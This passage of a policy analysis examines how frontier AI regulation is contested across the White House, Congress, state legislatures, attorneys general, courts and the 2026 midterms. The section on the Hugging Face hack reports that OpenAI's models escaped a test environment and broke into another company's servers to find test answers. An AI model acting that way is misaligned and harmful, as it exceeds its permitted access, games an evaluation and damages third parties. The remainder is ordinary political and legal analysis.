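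These counts are now old, and they cover AI of every kind, so they include a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for diagnostic software as well as a lab that wants to avoid pre-release testing. The records also miss much of what happens in the inner circle. American lobbying law requires lobbyists to report each quarter which issues they worked on and which agencies they contacted, but not which officials they spoke to or which side they took. It also exempts written information that an official has specifically asked for, so comments on a draft framework that the White House sent out might never appear. Lobbying records are therefore more useful for showing that the outer debate is open than for detecting a closed core.

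The organisations that want the framework published are also varied. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen signed a letter in September, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also include the National Fair Housing Alliance and an association of voice actors. The signatories disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which signed, objects to the framework as a burdensome "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the letter, wants enforceable federal rules.

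Congress is the easiest American venue for such groups to enter. Members have introduced bills to require testing before release. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put frontier oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". This challenges both the policy image and the venue, much like the challenge that took reactor safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission. But the leaders who kept platform bills off the floor also control when these bills get a vote. Meanwhile, states have passed their own AI laws.

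The European Union wrote its rules more publicly. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and these companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

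Open drafting did not give everyone equal influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had little chance to speak. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. Companies send the safety reports they prepare under the code to the Commission's AI Office, and the public normally sees a summary at most. As with bank capital after Dodd-Frank, many people could argue about the rules, but far fewer will see how officials apply them.

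### Insiders in open dispute

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Members of a closed policy community usually avoid public appeals like this.

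Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. He does not want a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he set out what a law should contain. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

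David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Stricter rules can protect the large companies that ask for them, because start-ups can't spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in sales. But the 60-to-90-day wait would apply only to labs with a much stronger model to use, which in practice are the leaders. It might keep the leaders in their current order, but it would give smaller competitors time to catch up.

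Sacks's charge is also premature, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as a feature of regulation, and Amodei's plan has not become regulation. Like Olney's letter about the ICC, the charge is a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. It could turn out to be right. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gives some reason for suspicion, because it would have preempted a great deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stricter rules than Sacks does, judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

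### What a count of capture can establish

Birhane and colleagues make the opposite accusation to Sacks's, that companies capture AI regulation mainly by resisting it. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, the revolving door and private meetings with regulators, and grouped them into five categories. They checked the list against 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters stories, and found 249 instances of the mechanisms across the 100 articles. The most frequent categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

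They state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". This limit is important because readers might easily use the number 249 that way. The number depends on what Reuters chose to report, and stories about successful and failed lobbying campaigns could both add to it. Some of the mechanisms are also very different from capture in the stricter sense. A company that breaks a copyright law has defied the authorities, which it would have little need to do if it controlled them.

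The list is still useful because it tells an investigator what to look for. Birhane and colleagues' review of earlier research also suggests that a noisy debate is not always an open one. In one study of 1,000 articles on AI, company representatives were by far the most quoted people, and nobody from civil society was among the top 25. Birhane and colleagues also call capture "an emergency", but their study was designed to describe the forms capture takes, so it can't support a judgement about how much of it there is.

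### The checklist applied

| | US pre-release testing | Congress | UK AI Security Institute | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A few labs and officials | Hundreds of organisations | Its staff and the labs they test | Nearly 1,000 in drafting |
| Barriers to entry | A leading model or an invitation | Low for lobbying | Technical skill and a lab's consent | Low for comments, higher for meetings |
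| Shared policy image | Partly: a security problem | No | Largely: a technical problem | No |
| Who controls the venue | The executive branch | Committee chairs and chamber leaders | Government, but it can't bind companies | European Commission |
| Visibility | Very low | High | Moderate | High for the text, low for company reports |
| Losers | Some go to court or the press | Go public | Have little to appeal against | Can refuse to sign, as Meta did |
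| Result | Closed to outsiders | Open | Fairly closed | Open in drafting, less so in use |

The pattern suggests a closed technical core inside an open issue network, an arrangement Cairney thought possible in any field. If so, the same few people should make the technical decisions, and debate among the many others involved should have little effect on those decisions. American pre-release testing fits both predictions so far. Three labs edited the draft, and by early November neither a lawsuit nor a letter from groups across the political spectrum had got the text published.

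The core does not qualify as a closed policy *community*, however, because that requires a stable membership with a shared view. The framework is four months old, so it is too early to know whether its membership is stable. Its members don't share a view of how far the government should control the labs. They have fought in court, and each side has accused the other of abusing its position. On the Marsh and Rhodes scale, the US core is like a policy community in that it is small and deliberately excludes others, but like an issue network in that its members are in conflict and have unequal power.

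This makes the core easier to break open than the fire service's committee was. The insiders are already split, so outsiders don't have to divide them, and a lab that loses inside has a reason to look for allies outside. But it may seek only allies who share its goals. Anthropic has appealed to the public for a law that would bind its rivals as well as itself, while redacting most of the evidence about its own research that METR found most useful. The dispute could also end with outsiders still excluded, if the labs and the White House agree on terms that suit them both and keep those terms in seven unpublished pages.

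## How AI disputes move between agencies, states and courts

A group that can't get into the talks on the federal early-access framework can still go to a state legislature, an attorney general or a judge. Critics of AI companies have tried all three, often taking the same complaint from one to the next. The companies and the Trump administration have gone venue shopping too.

Each venue has its own rules about who can start a case, and each suits some ways of framing AI better than others. The choice of venue therefore partly determines what the dispute is about.

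| Venue | Who can start a case | What it can order | Speed in one recent case | Image of AI that works best there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature | Any member with a bill | New duties and fines | 15 months from the SB 1047 veto to a weaker law in force | Public safety, child safety |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | Settlements, or penalties and injunctions through a court | Four months from a hack by OpenAI's models to a lawsuit | Consumer harm, child safety |
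| Private lawsuit | Anyone who can show an injury | Damages and injunctions | Under 15 months from the first prominent chatbot-death suit to a settlement | Consumer harm, contract and copyright |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Its commissioners | Demands for information, orders against unfair or deceptive conduct | Nearly seven months from a presidential order to a draft policy statement | Consumer harm, recently competitiveness |
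| President and departments | Officials | Export controls, funding conditions, lawsuits against states | Immediate, in the export controls on Anthropic | National security and competitiveness |
| Congress | Any member, though leaders control most votes | Almost anything, including preemption | No frontier AI law so far | All of them, which makes agreement harder |

### California's second attempt

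In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, though no comparable federal bill was close to passing.

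Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which might give the public false confidence about smaller models used in risky settings. He also asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires much less. Its main requirements, according to MultiState (2025), are that developers with annual revenue above $500 million write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. These developers must also publish and follow the frameworks. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require audits, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It took effect in January 2026.

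Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports. The company denied the accusation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an outside group can publicise a possible violation but can't take it to court.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law closer to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation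 and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's RAISE Act also seems to have lost its requirement for an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit as a duty in the original act, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement for large frontier developers as the first.

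New York went beyond California in two ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules, funded by fees on developers. If Baumgartner and Jones are right about lock-in, the office may matter more than the deadline.

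Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to its sponsor's account from Illinois Senate Democrats, the law has the same 72-hour deadline, shortened to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Latham & Watkins note that Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

The three laws spread as each state copied the one before and added something, whereas many states modeled their privacy laws on Virginia's weak version. But the additions came after both governors had obtained much weaker bills than their legislatures first passed.

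### Washington's campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before any of the three frontier laws existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did many Republican governors. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

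That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, and Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he would lose. Senate procedure also helped the opponents, because any senator can force votes on amendments to a budget bill. Leaders therefore couldn't quietly prevent a vote the way they had with the platform bills.

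After a similar attempt through the annual defence bill failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order had two main tools. The attorney general would form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

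A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration needed a court, an agency or Congress to do it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as mortgages and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

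That was a victory for xAI, though the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Colorado had already delayed the law once, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it in 2024.

In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerns frontier safety, and the equal protection argument would be hard to use against a law about catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

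In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement's theory, a state law that makes a company alter truthful AI output could force the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The statement used Colorado's law as its example, but Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, and judges don't have to accept that reading.

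The administration has also looked to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt two states' limits on municipal broadband. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that 24 attorneys general from both parties filed comments against using the FCC this way.

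In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has not passed one, so no federal statute preempts the states' frontier AI laws.

### The federal bills

The most serious proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act (June 2026), would have preempted state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose funding was then $15 million.

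In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would preempt state law so broadly that the country would be better off without it.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

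| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit |
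| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess risks continuously, with access to unredacted records |

Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. In California, a single violation costs at most $1 million.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. Anthropic had no such procedure to use when the Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June. No other federal official could restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, although officials might still claim that export controls rest on different grounds.

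In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their power to regulate businesses that use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

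On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would leave stricter state laws in place and override only weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version has better prospects there than it did in July. It would still need approval from the Senate and the president, and someone would have to decide which of two different laws was stricter.

Blackburn, who helped to defeat the moratorium, now has her own preemption bill. She wants "one federal rulebook for AI", and according to Biometric Update, the bill would impose a duty of care on developers and end Section 230. Her position is less contradictory than it looks, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, whereas her bill would create federal duties, including ones on catastrophic risk (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn).

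### One national rule or several

The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere. It can't sensibly build one version for Illinois and another for Ohio, so the strictest large state effectively sets the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Federal agencies also have technical staff and classified intelligence that few states could match. From January 2027, a company responding to a serious incident will have to meet different reporting deadlines in different states.

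So far, the burden of differing rules is smaller than this suggests. New York deliberately aligned its law with California's, and Crowell & Moring think the three laws already amount to "essentially a national framework". A company that meets the shortest deadline also meets the others. Frontier safety is also a small part of states' work on AI. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), it accounts for 5.4 per cent of the year's bills, while government's own use of AI accounts for 14.6 per cent. A broad preemption law would therefore remove many rules that have nothing to do with training a model.

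The argument for letting states experiment is that lawmakers can learn from each other's laws, and the record so far is fairly good. California found a version of frontier regulation that its governor would sign, New York shortened the deadline, and Illinois added audits. Congress could borrow from all three. But states have little evidence yet about whether any of these rules make models safer, because only California's is in force.

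A federal floor with strong duties would keep most of the advantages of both federal and state regulation. A federal ceiling would be reasonable only if the federal duties were at least as strong as the state ones and took effect when those ended. Otherwise developers would have weaker obligations in the years when their models were improving fastest.

### The Hugging Face hack

The first large test of SB 53 exposed a gap in the law. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, the company's models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI, to look for the answers (KQED). About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

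The federal bill's sponsors list loss of control as a critical incident without mentioning injury, so the FRONTIER Act might have covered the hack.

OpenAI then asked California for a tougher law that would require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity rules (Fortune, 2026). Two years earlier, the company had told the state to leave the subject to the federal government. The hack may have changed its position, but OpenAI also had less to fear from rules that would also apply to its competitors.

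Attorneys general used the hack to enter the dispute. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, citing recent incidents. They asked for a federal law that attorneys general could enforce and that would leave state rules in place (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

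California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Within four months, a hack too minor for the state's AI safety law had become the subject of a state lawsuit. The case is too new to have produced a ruling.

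### What attorneys general have won

Joint letters from attorneys general are quick and attract signatures from both parties, but companies don't have to obey them. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a complaint that also names its chief executive, Sam Altman (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Florida's Republican attorney general is suing mainly over harm to users, while California's Democratic attorney general is suing the same company over dangerous testing.

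The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more direct power over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a charity, is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so either official could have challenged a conversion in court. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. That October, they let it restructure on conditions. A safety committee under the nonprofit can require OpenAI to fix a model or halt its release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

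These duties are stronger than any in SB 53, but they depend on OpenAI having begun as a charity. Google and Meta were never charities, so an attorney general has no similar power over them. The committee did not prevent the Hugging Face hack, which took place during testing. By September, Bonta was investigating OpenAI, whose restructuring he had cleared (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

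The FTC has similar consumer-protection powers over companies nationwide but has rarely used them against frontier developers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to supply information about how their companion chatbots affect children. That December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, saying the order burdened innovation.

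### Private lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

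The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death coincided with the rise in searches for AI regulation, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company introduced parental controls the following month. Both companies changed their products before any trial, which suggests that the threat of a jury had some effect. But they made the changes voluntarily, and a settlement creates no precedent, so other developers have no new duty.

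The largest payment in an AI dispute has come from a copyright case. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but the settlement had almost no effect on the training of new models.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and call several practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). That law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which is probably why the groups stress that AI risks forced them to divert resources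 from other work (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

The New Mexico judge did not ban infinite scroll because an order against one company would favour its competitors. Suing five companies at once weakens that objection, but it strengthens another, that a single state judge would be deciding whether a whole industry may continue. The suit seems unlikely to succeed, though it could produce useful documents if it reaches the exchange of evidence.

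People who want faster AI development can also go to court. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of harming paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to slow development (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Even an unsuccessful antitrust case could discourage labs from coordinating on safety unless Congress protects them.

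xAI has been the most active litigant among the developers. Besides the Colorado and Minnesota cases, it sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). A district court refused to block the law, and by July xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. SB 53 also compels disclosure, so a broad ruling for xAI could give developers a way to attack it.

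### What developers now have to do

State legislatures have produced nearly all the general duties that bind frontier developers in the United States. Most of these duties require a developer to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report certain incidents. Each company decides how much risk its plan allows, and none of the three states can refuse permission for a release. Because a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, it has a reason to promise little. The Illinois audits should make evasion harder, but they will check compliance more than the quality of the plan.

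Moratorium votes, joint letters, the December 2025 order and the FTC's draft statement have mainly moved the dispute from one venue to another. But the Senate vote also pushed supporters of preemption towards offering federal duties in return. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would regulate developers more strictly than any state does. It would also override Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit takes place.

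## Polls and elections: whether a wider fight helps AI safety advocates

The FRONTIER Act can't become law without votes in Congress, and the people who most want such rules disagree about whether public anger at AI will help pass them. AI safety advocates here means people who want binding limits on frontier AI chiefly because they fear a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that escape human control. Many other Americans are angry about AI because of electricity bills, jobs, children's safety or the power of large companies, and advocates have to decide whether to join forces with them.

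### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety advocates should not build a movement. He said that arguments about losing control of AI have never attracted a large political following, so organisers would have to recruit people who care more about jobs, the environment or inequality.

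Members of a movement also commit to specific demands and tend to see any change as betrayal, but useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had built a following around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, they would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a safety movement to drift towards whatever its members find more pressing. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that do nothing about frontier risk.

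He also thinks a movement would damage what advocates already have. In his view, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety donors had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, or fake grass-roots support. Moderates can benefit from a militant wing only if outsiders see the two as separate, but safety groups often share funders. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

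Leicht's *Seductive Salience* later extended the argument to publicity in general. He argues that once voters care about some aspect of AI, politicians attach it to whatever they already campaign on, so support for a measure depends more on prices, unemployment and its sponsors' popularity than on its merits. He accepts that publicity works well for stopping things, and that nobody could get large-scale redistribution through Congress without it. But he thinks frontier safety needs precise rules, because a clumsy one could push labs to keep their best models for internal use. His example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom safety advocates had courted. He considers it badly designed and thinks it has almost no chance of passing. He would rather have specialists on both sides settle such questions quietly before the public takes an interest,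 though he admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him.

### The replies

Supporters of a movement have told Leicht that public support matters in elections regardless of who organised it. Others argue that companies will spend heavily to avoid regulation unless advocates make it a public issue. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, took a similar view at a discussion reported by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. He said "we need to go big" because AI is moving too fast to address one issue at a time. He wants product liability rules and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment.

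Leicht answers that companies should compromise now because a populist backlash would otherwise leave them worse off. That is a good reason to negotiate only if companies believe the threat, and much of what movement builders want to do is make it believable. Quiet negotiation may also exclude safety advocates, as the secrecy of the early-access framework suggests.

The FRONTIER Act is better evidence for Leicht. Its sponsors, one from each party, wrote a strict bill without a mass campaign behind them. It has not had a floor vote, however, and quiet bargaining may work well for drafting a bill but poorly for getting it passed.

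### Support and salience in the polls

Polls taken around the November 2026 midterm elections show that many more voters want AI companies restrained than vote on the issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of these results, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds a pre-election NBC poll.

| Survey | What respondents said | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
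| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC, October | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

These figures conflict less than they appear. NBC's 56 per cent combines the 23 per cent who said "crucial" with the 33 per cent who said "major", and the share who said "crucial" nearly matches AP's figure. People can call any number of issues major but can name only one as the most important. In the same NBC exit poll, 90 per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living and 74 per cent the war in Iran.

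TrueDot also tested how much the wording mattered. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that second half, 33 per cent reported any influence. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey, and Cygnal is a Republican firm, so both may have had reasons to play the issue down. But NBC's October poll produced the same 3 per cent as TrueDot's.

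Support for restraint is much broader. According to Mills, Cygnal's respondents ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data centre being built in their community. Lundry puts opposition at 76 per cent nationally and 62 per cent among Republicans.

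The issue has also grown quickly. According to Reason, data centres were practically a non-issue only a year earlier. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's environmental effects had risen over the past year. But both trends are about data centres and the environment. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't measure how many voters had dangerous models in mind.

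### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. By the usual count, from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, opponents of development won 40 of 41. Mills explains that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry, who ran his own tracker, counted 46 wins out of 47. The one exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota. Lundry's six extra measures may be ones whose wording didn't mention data centres, since he included nine of those.

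The margins were large. Across about 260,000 votes, the restrictive side took 73 per cent. Its average share varied with what the measure asked:

| Type of measure | Measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisory vote on having data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
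| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General procedures for large developments | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for large data centres and passed with 87 per cent.

The last row of the table should worry safety advocates, because frontier AI laws consist mostly of procedures, and voters were more willing to stop a building they could picture than to approve a review process. The comparison is flawed, though, because the five procedural measures didn't mention data centres and some voters may not have realised what the measures were about.

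Local votes also overstate national opposition, because most places without a controversial project had nothing to vote on. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40 per cent to 40, on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. If fear of AI itself were the main reason for opposition, distance should matter much less.

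### What the wider fight is about

Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of that issue people could vote against. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, 15 per cent AI harms, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. "AI harms" could cover anything from lost jobs to extinction.

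Some of the anger was about who holds power. In TrueDot's survey, 28 per cent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. Brookings describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for larger debates, including those over inequality and the influence of technology billionaires. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills's panel that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. Some people in the pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether data centres would be used to spy on them.

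Many people now oppose AI companies, but the conflict is more between residents and developers, or between ordinary people and the rich, than over whether models are safe. This is the displacement that Schattschneider described. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that campaigners could steer concern about concrete harms towards safety testing. There is little sign of that in the midterms so far, but few campaigns seem to have tried it.

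Opposition to data centres might still reduce frontier risk directly, since developers need computing power to train larger models. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned American expansion. But a company refused permission in Ohio can build in another state or abroad, and it can reserve more of its existing computers for training. A moratorium also would not make developers test their models.

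### Who paid for the campaigns

Most AI money in the election came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the main spenders into three camps.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants binding rules for frontier labs. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic said the nonprofit couldn't spend the gift on elections. The gift still frees other donors' money for campaigning, which weakens the condition.

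The populist camp consists mainly of two groups. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together is run by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups aim to turn AI industry money into a liability for any politician who takes it. If they succeed, they will also hurt Public First, because its best-known backer is a frontier lab.

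The published totals differ because they measure different things:

- **$72.3 million** is Gage's figure for reported spending for or against candidates, as of 6 November. The industry side spent $27.9 million of it, and the safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million.
- **$79 million** comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It covers 68 congressional seats and presumably includes more groups or later filings.
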